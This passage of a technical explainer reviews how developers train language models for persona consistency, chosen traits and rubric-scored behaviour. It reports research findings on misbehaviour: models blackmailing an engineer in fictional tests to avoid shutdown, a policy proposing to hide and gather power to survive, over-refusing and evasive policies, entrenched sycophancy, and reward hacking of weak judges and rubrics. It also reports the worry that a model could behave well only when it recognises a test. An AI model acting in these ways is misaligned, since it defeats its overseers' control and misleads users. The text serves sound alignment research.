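Q&A consistency is a third measure, alongside line-to-line and prompt-to-line consistency. The judge model writes five multiple-choice questions about the persona, the simulated person answers them after each turn, and the score is the share of answers that match the persona. An inconsistent model can also score well on this measure. The quiz prompt includes the persona description, so a model can contradict its persona throughout the conversation and still copy the right answers from the description.

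To check the judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, they asked 30 people to rate lines of dialogue from 1 (completely inconsistent) to 6 (completely consistent). They counted ratings of 4 or more as consistent and measured how often the judge's verdict matched:

| Task | Prompt-to-line (%) | Line-to-line (%) | Q&A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended chat | 74.6 | 94.3 | 49.6 |
| Education | 90.0 | 89.8 | 71.9 |
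| Mental health | 88.2 | 89.8 | 78.2 |

The Q&A result for open-ended chat is no better than chance. The line-to-line results look excellent, but a judge that passed every line would probably also have matched people often, because most models rarely contradicted themselves. People agreed with one another only about 70% of the time (69% in the paper's text, 73% in a table), so their ratings were not a very firm standard for the judge.

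The judge also made obvious mistakes. In one sample conversation, it wrote that a student's question fitted the student's learning style, but then marked the question as a contradiction. That error lowered the conversation's score from 1.0 to 0.8.

Any of the three measures could serve as a reward. The researchers chose prompt-to-line consistency because, they said, it matched human intuition most reliably and took little compute. The table only partly supports the first reason, since line-to-line consistency agreed better with human judgment in two of the three tasks. A better reason is that line-to-line consistency misses drift from the persona. In open-ended chat, the untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.992 on line-to-line consistency but 0.619 on prompt-to-line. In longer conversations, two models strayed further from their personas while their line-to-line scores rose.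 The researchers suspect that lines which stray from a persona tend to agree with one another. In one example, a model playing a woman from West Virginia copied its partner's sentence about the parks of Duluth, Minnesota, and kept repeating it.

Training began with supervised fine-tuning of the Llama model on simulated conversations from three small models. Multi-turn reinforcement learning with PPO then repeated these steps:

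1. The simulated person and the fixed partner hold a whole conversation.
2. The judge compares each of the simulated person's lines with the persona description, without seeing the rest of the conversation.
3. PPO treats each line as one action, with the conversation so far as its context and the judge's score as its reward.

The researchers also tried Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) after the same fine-tuning. KTO learns from a fixed set of responses, each labelled desirable or undesirable, and here the labels came from rounded consistency scores. These are the prompt-to-line scores:

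| Task | Starting model | Fine-tuning | KTO | PPO | PPO's gain over the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended chat | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 | 58.5% |
| Education | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 | 20.6% |
| Mental health | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 | 37.6% |

The gains are relative, so 58.5% means a rise of 36 points on a 100-point scale. In open-ended chat, nearly all of the gain came from fine-tuning, and the reward added only 0.001. In the other two tasks, the reward added 0.17 and 0.34 to the fine-tuned model's score. Abdulhai and colleagues likewise say that reinforcement learning helps most in complex settings such as therapy and education.

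The comparison put fine-tuning at a disadvantage because the training conversations apparently included lines that broke character. Fine-tuning only on lines the judge had approved would have shown more clearly whether the task needed a reward.

The evaluation also used the same measure and judge as the reward, along with existing personas, so part of the gain could come from learning what this judge accepts. Line-to-line and Q&A scores for the trained models would have been a partial check, but the paper reports only prompt-to-line scores. It says human ratings of the trained models confirmed the improvement but does not give those ratings separately.

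Two further tests checked for side effects. In the first, AlpacaEval 2, which tests general instruction-following, the trained model won 22.5% of comparisons and the original won 22.9%, so that ability seems intact. In the second, another judge model rated the quality of ten conversations per task. The simulated patients scored 40% for adaptivity and 35% for informativeness, which might indicate a lazy policy. There are no ratings from before training, so we can't tell whether the reward caused these scores.

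The study also didn't test whether the simulated people became more realistic, or whether training a tutor or therapist model with them would improve it. Real patients change their minds and sometimes get better. The researchers acknowledge that their reward may penalise such changes.

### The case for optimising self-consistency

*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should make consistency a general training target. Standard training scores each response separately, but some failures, such as sycophancy, can be detected only by comparing responses.

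One proposal is a function φ that takes several related prompts and their responses, and returns 0 if the responses are related as they should be and −1 if they aren't. Training then maximises the average of φ alongside an ordinary objective. The required relation can be invariance, where a change to the prompt should leave the answer the same, or equivariance, f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), where a change g to the prompt should produce a predictable change g′ in the answer. If g negates a statement, for example, the answer should switch between "true" and "false". A model that answers "true" to everything fails this test, but a model can pass it by getting every statement backwards.

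The framework also covers models' self-reports, such as stated confidence. Answers given with 70% confidence should be right about 70% of the time, although checking this requires known answers.

The practical argument is that judging whether two responses agree is easier than writing the right response, and can often be done without knowing the correct answer. Developers could also reuse the same methods for many traits instead of devising a separate fix for each. Pres and colleagues suggest that training on some kinds of consistency might carry over to others, much as instruction training carries over to new instructions, but they report no experiment of their own.

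They concede several limits:

- A model can satisfy φ with unhelpful answers, such as ones so cautious that they never contradict anything. They therefore recommend also rewarding helpfulness, or keeping the policy close to its earlier behaviour.
- Consistency may make a model rigid on tasks where the right response depends on context.
- If φ comes from a reward model trained on human feedback, the policy can exploit that model's errors as it would any other's.
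- Consistent behaviour and explanations do not guarantee honesty.
- Strong pressure for consistency could encourage a model to form a stable picture of itself, which might help it recognise when it is being tested. A model with bad aims could use this to behave well only under scrutiny.

Staying close to earlier behaviour helps only if that behaviour was good. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open models to behave badly, then applied seven consistency methods. These reduced sycophancy in only 25% of 174 runs, and the two methods based on pairs of clean and biased prompts increased it on average. The same methods reduced reward hacking in most runs, but so did fine-tuning on a single ordinary response per prompt, so consistency may not have caused the reduction.

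Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy survives consistency training because a model that flatters users in much the same way each time is already consistent, so the training reinforces the flattery. Among the Llama models, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in those that had only been pretrained before the experiment and by close to zero in those with instruction training. Africa and Mani therefore advise developers to reduce sycophancy before they train for consistency, and to test for it again afterwards.

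## Training a preference model for a chosen trait

A program can score a model's consistency by comparing its answers, but it can't score curiosity, modesty or the absence of any stated wish for power. For traits like these, a developer can ask a language model which of two responses better fits a written principle, repeat this for tens of thousands of pairs, and train a preference model on its choices. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls this approach Constitutional AI because a list of written principles (the constitution) replaces human labellers.

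A detailed public account of the method for chosen traits comes from Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. Their recipe has five steps:

1. Write prompts that bring out the trait.
2. Sample two responses to each prompt.
3. Have a model choose between the responses according to a written principle.
4. Fit a preference model to the choices.
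5. Train the policy against the preference model with reinforcement learning.

The researchers chose five traits to discourage: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a tendency to seek risk, and insistence on having an identity. The work is dated, since its largest models, at 175 billion parameters, were far weaker than current ones, and Anthropic has since changed how it trains character. But a developer who follows the method today still has to make the same choices at each step.

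### Prompts

People can write the prompts themselves to control every question, or use a model to generate many more. Kundu and colleagues wrote 44 questions by hand and used them as examples from which a pretrained model generated almost 20,000 more for each trait. Typical generated questions were "How do you think you could become more powerful?" and "Does a human have the right to terminate your existence?"

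To make the prompts broader in a second dataset, the researchers had a model invent more traits, kept the relevant ones, and generated 97,706 questions across the longer list. With the same principles, these questions produced a preference model that was better at recognising ordinary harmful responses, such as toxic remarks or illegal advice.

All of these prompts were conversational, which matters if the policy will later act on its own. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. In fictional tests where the model could send emails and take other actions, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers later added tool definitions and more varied background instructions to some of the training chats. Behaviour on the tests then improved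 faster, even though the tools were no use for the requests in those chats. The gain was small, but the change takes little effort.

### Response pairs

A pair of responses is useful only if the two differ in the trait. Kundu and colleagues sampled both from one Anthropic model. They had stopped its helpfulness training early because a fully trained model gives more uniform responses.

They also compared generators of 6.4, 22 and 175 billion parameters, keeping the prompts, principles and labelling model the same. The preference model trained on pairs from the 6.4-billion-parameter generator did consistently better than the models trained on pairs from the larger two, even though the largest generator's responses are more accurate and coherent.

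The researchers' tentative explanation is that two responses from a large model often mean the same thing in different words. The labelling model then has to choose between them based on wording or structure, and the preference model learns patterns unrelated to the trait. Sampling the large model at a higher temperature, which makes its choice of words more random, barely helped. That fits the explanation if temperature varies the wording more than the meaning, but the researchers did not settle the question.

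A developer can check for this problem by reading a sample of pairs and counting those in which both responses show the trait equally. If there are many, the developer can instruct a model to show the trait in one response and omit the instruction for the other. This makes the responses differ in the trait, but if they come from different models, they will also differ in style and length, and the preference model may learn those differences instead.

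### Labels and principles

The labelling model in the 2023 work was a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters. Its prompt contained a few solved examples, followed by the question, a principle and the two responses, marked A and B. The researchers took the probabilities the model gave to "A" and "B" as the next token and rescaled them to sum to 1. For example, if the probabilities were 0.56 and 0.24, the label for A would be 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.7.

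A developer can keep such a label as a probability or round it to 1. With a label q and a score difference d = r(A) − r(B), the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

loss = −q log sigmoid(d) − (1 − q) log(1 − sigmoid(d)).

The loss is lowest when sigmoid(d) = q. The best lead for a label of 0.7 is therefore log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, while a label of 1 pushes the lead up without limit. Probabilities preserve the labelling model's uncertainty. Rounding makes the labels compatible with human choices, which are usually all-or-nothing, and the researchers rounded when they mixed the model's labels with human ones. For another dataset, they limited the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6 because earlier work had found that this made the trained model's behaviour more robust. The best lead for a label of 0.6 is only 0.41 points.

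Each trait had four principles, and the software drew one at random for each pair. Anthropic had found earlier that varying the principle made preference models more robust than using a single one. Averaging the verdicts under all four might give better labels, but it would take four times as much labelling.

The principles for power all favour humility and obedience, but those for identity conflict. One selects the response that "indicates greater belief in the continuity of identity", while another favours responses that avoid implying an identity that persists over time. The same pair could get opposite labels depending on which principle is drawn. Labelling a few hundred pairs under every principle would reveal such conflicts before training.

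A principle can also lack an upper limit. One risk principle favours the response that "really enjoys and prefers minimal risk", so a response that advises against every investment would beat any sensible advice. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) specifies a degree of caution instead. Its model should take a sure $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, but take a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5. The character description includes a formula and the phrase "risk-averse, not timid". Even so, one of the four trained models was too cautious on every test question close to the threshold.

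Dhoot and colleagues also varied the wording. On all four models, statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better than procedures to follow in given situations. Adding worked examples usually made the result worse. The study used a training method without a preference model, so these findings may not apply to principles for labelling pairs.

Kundu and colleagues (2023) also compared principles written for each trait with general ones. They wrote nine principles about what is good for humanity and used them to relabel the pairs they had already collected for the five traits, so only the principles changed. The trait principles led to slightly better detection of the traits, while the general ones led to better detection of ordinary harm. With the general principles, the preference model did poorly on identity, favouring the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, perhaps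 because an AI's sense of identity is only weakly related to the good of humanity.

General principles save work, but they leave the meaning of "good for humanity" to the labelling model. The researchers call this a potentially huge problem because the interpretation depends on the culture, language and period of the training text. Specific principles are a better starting point for a developer who wants one particular trait.

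### Size of the preference model

Kundu and colleagues tested their preference models on nine datasets of about 1,000 questions each. These covered desires for power, survival, self-replication, self-identity and not being shut down; two kinds of desire to keep options open; discomfort with a lack of power; and risk-seeking. Most questions gave a statement, such as one about shaping the world to serve the speaker's goals, and asked whether the model would say it. The preference model passed if it scored the harmless answer above the risky one.

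The 175-billion-parameter trait model did much better than two preference models of the same size that Anthropic had trained on human labels. It was also reasonably good at recognising 14 traits it had not been trained on, including narcissism and psychopathy.

When the researchers trained smaller models on the same comparisons, performance jumped somewhere between 52 and 175 billion parameters rather than rising steadily with size. The 52-billion-parameter model did fairly well on survival, risk-seeking and power but worse on the rest. The jump was clear only with pairs from the smaller generators, because no preference model trained on the 175-billion-parameter generator's pairs did very well.

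Those parameter counts don't carry over to current models, which do far more at a given size. But given the jump, a failed experiment with a small preference model is weak evidence against the principles or the pairs, so it makes sense to try a larger model before rewriting them.

As the larger models got better at detecting the traits, they became less accurate on a set of 500 pairs that tested for ordinary harm.

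Kundu and colleagues make clear that the nine datasets measure only stated preferences, and they do not claim that the models have desires. A preference model that penalises the sentence "I want more power" might still give a high score to a plan for quietly acquiring it, and these tests would not detect this.

### Choice of base model

A preference model starts out as an ordinary language model and keeps some of that model's biases after preference training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models, four built on Google's Gemma and six on Meta's Llama.

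The researchers wrote 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half asking for the worst thing instead. Each reward model scored possible one-word answers. They then looked at words that psychologists classify as agency (individual goals, as in "success" or "freedom") or communion (relationships, as in "love" or "friendship").

For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Among the ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

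Reward models from different developers also differ in their training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They fitted a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma to the same comparisons with the same settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them narrowed during the first third of training but then remained. Training on roughly 100,000 comparisons largely removed it, although a third model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both at that point. In reward models from another group, a large gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that group's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text and may preserve its leanings too.

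The split was already there in the base models. The researchers showed this using the link between policies and rewards that underlies direct preference optimisation. Under this link, any two language models imply a reward that would turn the first into the second, based on log(second model's probability / first model's probability). This log ratio gives extreme values to words that neither model would ever say, so the researchers multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities. A word that goes from a probability of 0.2 to 0.6 then scores 0.4 × log 3 = 0.44, while one that goes from a trillionth to a billionth scores almost zero. In the reward that would turn the small Gemma into the small Llama, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, and the gap generally grew with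 model size.

This evidence is limited because it comes mostly from one-word answers, and the study measured reward scores without training policies against them. General preference data also rarely concerns freedom or love, so comparisons that directly target a trait may override a base model's leanings with less data. But the 2023 work had only about 20,000 comparisons per trait, well below the amount that closed the gap in this study. A developer with a dataset of that size could use it to train preference models from base models in two families, then read the responses on which their scores disagree most.

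### Three policies, three preference models

For the last step, Kundu and colleagues trained three policies from the same starting point, a 175-billion-parameter model partly trained for helpfulness. All three practised on the same prompts for 500 steps. Half of the prompts were ordinary requests for help, a quarter were attempts to provoke harmful responses, and a quarter concerned the traits. The policies differed in the preference model that scored them:

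| Policy | Comparisons labelled by a model | Comparisons labelled by people |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity only | 97,706, using the humanity principles | None |
| Humanity and helpfulness | 97,706, using the humanity principles | 97,706 on helpfulness |
| Standard Constitutional AI | 97,706, on harmful requests | 97,706 on helpfulness |

The researchers asked each policy 65 difficult questions about the five traits and scored the responses with the trait preference model, which none of the policies had trained against. Both humanity policies expressed much less desire for power or survival than the standard one. One question was what the model would do if others might take away something essential to its survival. A typical response from the standard policy suggested hiding it and building power to deter them. The policy trained on humanity and helpfulness replied that it would not deceive or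 harm anyone just to survive.

In conversations with crowdworkers, that policy was also about as helpful as the standard one and nearly as harmless. The humanity-only policy became steadily less helpful. It was at its best after about 250 steps, then grew evasive, often opening with "I am not designed to". When asked to choose between immortality and limitless power, the starting model picked immortality and gave reasons. By step 500, the policy declined to advise on such matters and offered mental health resources.

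The preference model explains this behaviour. Its data contained no comparisons labelled for helpfulness, so its training did little to make it penalise empty answers. It also scored responses to the ordinary requests that made up half of the practice prompts. Declining to hold any view is an easy way to score well, because a response that says nothing expresses no desire for power. After early training had removed the unwanted statements, later training raised the score by removing other content.

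Kundu and colleagues hypothesise that the missing helpfulness data is the cause, and the second policy's results support this. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of that data, because they also rounded the labels for the second policy's preference model.

Whether the evasive policy looked good depended on the measure of harm:

- Crowdworkers compared pairs of responses, with instructions to prefer the less evasive one if both were harmless. By this measure the humanity-only policy matched the standard one after 250 steps and had got worse by step 500.
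- A separate model predicted how harmful people would rate each conversation, on a scale from 0 to 4, without penalising evasion. By this measure the humanity-only policy improved throughout and finished as the best of the three.

A developer who had only the second measure would have picked the least useful policy. The yes-or-no questions also stopped being informative, because both humanity policies avoided expressing any opinion. They answered "No" to nearly everything, including whether they would say that their country should welcome immigrants.

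Stopping at 250 steps would have avoided most of the damage, but someone would have had to read the responses to know when to stop. Adding helpfulness comparisons worked better, since the resulting policy kept improving for the full 500 steps.

### Anthropic's character training

Anthropic later used the recipe to encourage traits as well as discourage them. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes the method, which the company first applied to Claude 3. Researchers wrote a list of traits in the first person, such as "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear". Claude then did the rest of the data work:

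1. It wrote messages that a person might send and that bore on a trait, such as questions about values.
2. It read the list of traits and wrote several responses to each message in keeping with them.
3. It ranked its own responses by how well they fitted the character.

Anthropic trained a preference model on the rankings. Every response was meant to show the trait, so the preference model learns finer distinctions than in the 2023 work, where one response might show the trait and the other might not. A single model wrote the messages, wrote the responses and ranked them, so any misreading of a trait could affect all three steps. Anthropic says its researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour, but it gives no measurements.

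The company mostly chose broad traits, such as curiosity and open-mindedness, over particular opinions. It also decided against training Claude to say it had no views. Models pick up leanings during training, so a model that denied having any would seem more objective than it is.

### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods often don't use a separate preference model. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the first open version of character training. A stronger model plays the character, while the model being trained answers the same prompts normally. The researchers then train the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, treating the in-character response as the better one. Afterwards the model writes about its own character and talks to a copy of itself, and the researchers fine-tune it on 12,000 of these texts.

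Maiya and colleagues trained three small models on 11 characters, from humorous to malicious. To avoid relying on the models' self-descriptions, they told a model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and a judge model inferred the choice from its response. Across 25,000 such choices, they ranked about 150 traits by how often the model chose them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on a "loving" character.

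The self-written texts made the character more stable. In one test, the original model gave the first response in a conversation and the trained model continued it. A classifier then tried to recognise the character, and its accuracy was scored from 0 to 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.79 without the texts and 0.95 with them.

The researchers report little effect on general ability, but in their results Qwen 2.5 7B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.4% after training on the loving character. The same model served as teacher and judge in several experiments, which could make the method look better than it is.

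Dhoot and colleagues trained on the policy's own responses instead. Their method resembles the one Han and colleagues used against sycophancy, except that the frozen copy of the model has the character description in its instructions. The Gemma models came close to matching the copy's behaviour on the main test, while the Qwen models improved much less. But when the researchers changed the question format, the Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on examples in the original format. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, an unintended effect.

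In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long constitution that explains the reasons behind them. Claude uses this document to produce several kinds of training data, which still include rankings of possible responses.

Kutasov and colleagues found that Anthropic's existing preference model was poorly calibrated on what good behaviour looks like in situations that tempt a model to act unethically, which is one reason to use more than a preference model. Fine-tuning on responses to such situations, after a judge model had filtered out the bad ones, lowered the rate of unethical actions in tests from 22% to 15%. Filtering with the preference model instead worked even less well for this reason. Training on responses that reasoned openly about ethics lowered the rate to about 3%.

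They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems, which cut the rate of blackmail in tests from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were first trained on different descriptions of their values. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* applies a similar method to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, starting from a short list of traits.

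It is unclear how much of this needs reinforcement learning. *A list of research directions in character training* notes that some character changes appear under many training methods, including plain fine-tuning. Kutasov and colleagues see their documents and examples as a supplement to good reinforcement learning, and warn that these would probably not stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

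Khursheed and colleagues, whose models did learn to cheat when coding tasks rewarded it, used a judge model instead of a trained preference model. Their constitution included two arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for American companies, which made learning easy to measure. The trained models almost always followed both. Honesty was harder to instil. The rate of lying on factual questions fell during fine-tuning, then returned almost to its original level during reinforcement learning.

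In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of these requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. By step 120, there was little difference. In 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The figure for the original model was 34%.

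## Scoring with written criteria and judge models

When a developer labels pairs according to written principles and fits a preference model to the labels, the principles themselves are not used while the policy trains. The developer can instead use a list of written criteria, called a rubric, throughout training. A judge model checks which criteria each rollout meets, and a program turns those verdicts into the reward.

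### From criteria to a number

Suppose a developer wants a model to give candid feedback, and a user says they are putting their savings into a café on a street that already has four. Here are two possible responses:

- Response A: "The four other cafés are your biggest risk, because they already share the street's customers. Before you sign a lease, count how many people each one serves in a week."
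- Response B: "What an inspiring idea! Your biggest risk is the competition, so do some market research first."

A four-item rubric might score them like this:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the other cafés as a main risk | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains why they are a risk | 3 | Yes | No |
| Suggests a specific way to check the risk | 2 | Yes | No |
| Praises the plan without giving a reason | −3 | No | Yes |

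Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that gives credit both for meeting a wanted criterion and for avoiding a fault. Ignoring minus signs,

score = (weights of wanted criteria met + weights of faults avoided) / sum of all weights.

Response A scores (4 + 3 + 2 + 3)/12 = 1, and response B scores 4/12 = 0.33. An empty response would score 3/12 for avoiding the praise, but this doesn't reward silence. The formula is equivalent to giving every response those 3 points and deducting them from responses that flatter, and GRPO subtracts any points common to all the rollouts.

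In their study, the judge receives the prompt, the response and the whole rubric at once, and returns an explanation and a true-or-false verdict for each criterion. If a criterion has several parts, the response must satisfy all of them. For a fault, the judge reports only whether it is present, and the program does the subtraction.

Changing a rubric takes minutes. If the policy still flatters users, the developer can move the last weight from −3 to −6, and the new weight applies to the next batch of rollouts. With a preference model, the same change usually requires collecting or relabelling comparisons. The verdicts also show that response B lost points for praise, a missing explanation and vague advice, while a preference model would return only a number.

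In this example, a lenient judge might wrongly accept "do some market research" as a specific check, which would raise response B's score to 0.5. A response that repeated A and added ten invented statistics about failed cafés would still score 1, because the rubric doesn't mention false claims.

### From principles to rubrics

In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained an early reward model that takes written principles as part of its input. They had a language model compare pairs of responses under each of several principles. They then built training examples from random selections of those principles, reversing the meaning of some, and took each label from the principle that separated the two responses most clearly. The reversed principles helped the reward model learn to apply prohibitions.

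During reinforcement learning, the reward model scored responses against three principles drawn at random for each prompt. The researchers could add principles without retraining the reward model, and did so when the policy began to end its answers with self-praise. Their 70-billion-parameter assistant scored 7.4 on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, compared with 6.9 for Llama 2 Chat, which was trained with over a million human preference labels.

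OpenAI then used a judge's verdicts directly as a reward. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted a chat model to refuse unsafe requests briefly and without moralising, and to answer safe ones. They split this into yes-or-no statements, such as whether a response criticises the user, and took the judge's probability of "yes" for each. The reward was

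helpfulness score from a preference model + sum of (weight × probability of "yes").

To set the weights, the researchers generated four responses of known quality for each of about 6,700 prompts. For an unsafe request, these might be a perfect refusal, two clumsy refusals and one response with the forbidden content. They then fitted the weights so that each response scored at least one point higher than any worse one. The fitting took a couple of minutes on a laptop because there were only about 20 weights for each kind of response. People labelled 518 responses, which the researchers used to tune the judge's instructions.

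Members of the team compared the trained models without knowing which had written each response:

| Reward | Free of unsafe content (%) | Safe requests not refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 |
| With human safety labels | 100 | 84.7 |
| With rules | 97.3 | 97.0 |

The rules gave the best balance, though the improvement over helpfulness alone was modest. The F1 score, which combines the two columns, was 97.1 for the rules, 95.8 for helpfulness alone and 91.7 for human labels.

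The human labels also failed to convey some instructions to the preference model. In the first run, the policy refused every safe request in the evaluation. The comparisons contained too few low-ranked refusals of safe requests for the preference model to learn that such refusals were bad. Some labellers also favoured responses with a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to people in other countries.

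A written rule avoids these problems only if the judge can apply it. Mu and colleagues tested judges of four sizes and found that accuracy rose from 44% for the smallest to 94% for the largest. Larger judges also led to policies that refused fewer safe requests.

Neither system is current, but rubric-based training has become common. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a shift from fixed principles to separate rubrics for each prompt, and to rubrics that change as the policy trains. It reports that DeepSeek-V4's developers used rubrics for tasks that are hard to verify, and that GLM-5's developers wrote criteria for qualities such as creativity and consistency in long dialogues.

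Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed demonstration of control through weights in *From Constitutions to Control*. They used a language model to turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 criteria. Each criterion covers one behaviour, and a higher score always means more of it, so excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback have separate criteria. A judge can't recognise sycophancy from a single response, since agreement may be sincere, so it compares the response with new ones to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed.

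The researchers first fitted the weights to a model's own rankings of responses, and the fitted weights rewarded sycophancy. When the researchers penalized sycophancy instead, the trained models were much less sensitive to users' opinions, even on topics absent from training. A preference model fitted to the same rankings could have picked up the same bias without anyone noticing. However, weights can't remove a real conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Raising the reward for fulfilling requests made the models both more helpful and more harmful.

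Gaebler and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the highest-scoring response from a fixed set of candidates. The models therefore had little opportunity to find new ways of exploiting the rubric, whereas a policy trained with reinforcement learning can do so.

The main running cost is the judge. One of the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues used 12,519 prompts, 16 rollouts per prompt and five passes through the data, or about a million responses to grade. Grading each criterion in a separate call would multiply the number of calls, so a cheap judge is very tempting. Rubrics also need careful writing, because the judge scores only the criteria someone wrote down, whereas a preference model can pick up distinctions that nobody put into words.

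### Judges that credit unmet criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much using a weaker judge matters. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical prompts and, separately, on science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they ran training once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded responses for evaluation only. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

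Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the apparent new progress was false. The judge's score was still rising, but the panel's had levelled off. The false share also grew by about 25 points in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so a more capable policy did not solve the problem.

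The researchers used a language model to sort 53,447 of these errors. In 36%, the judge passed a multi-part criterion when the response met only part of it. In 35% it credited something the response had only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Splitting multi-part criteria seems a sensible precaution, though the study didn't test it.

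Some of the remaining 15–28% disagreement in the strong judge's runs may be the panel's mistakes, even though the measure counts only unanimous rejections. On a separate set of responses graded by medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. GPT-4o-mini did worse on the same test, which supports the main comparison.

Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, sampled responses, and measured how much less probable those responses became when the policy saw only the original prompt. This gap narrows as the policy learns to write the same kind of response without the rubric. In the runs with the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing midway through training. In all four runs, the gap was at its narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

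The untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when its instructions included the medical rubric, and 0.25 when they did not. No trained policy reached 0.75 without the rubric. A developer could use responses generated with the rubric as fine-tuning examples, provided that a high rubric score means a good response.

### Rubrics that leave things out

A high rubric score often didn't mean a good response, even with a strong judge. For the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel compared the trained model with the original on 500 prompts. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them. Better grading can't fix this, because the same three models made both comparisons.

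The ratings without rubrics, from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is the kind of criteria the rubrics used. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward including something, such as a particular fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9% went to criteria that forbid something or require the judge to check whether claims are true. Adding a sentence can satisfy a criterion of the first kind but almost never break one, so a policy can keep gaining points by adding material.

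The policy's behaviour fits this explanation. Its responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The share of presence criteria they met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, with the largest rise for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The share of correctness and restraint criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational because they didn't train on a rubric with different proportions. They also did only one run per setting. Judges without a rubric had instructions to count false claims and mark down long lists with several errors, which may also have widened the gap. Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was almost the same. The trained model may therefore have become wordier at much the same error rate, though a patient reading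 its answers would still see more false statements.

This run's score on HealthBench, an outside benchmark with criteria written by doctors, rose from 0.21 to 0.32. That doesn't settle whether its answers improved, because presence criteria make up 76% of HealthBench's weight, and judges shown the same model's answers without the rubric rated them slightly worse overall than the original model's.

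A stronger judge still helped. In medicine, overall quality fell by about 2.3 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 respectively.

### Dropping criteria at random

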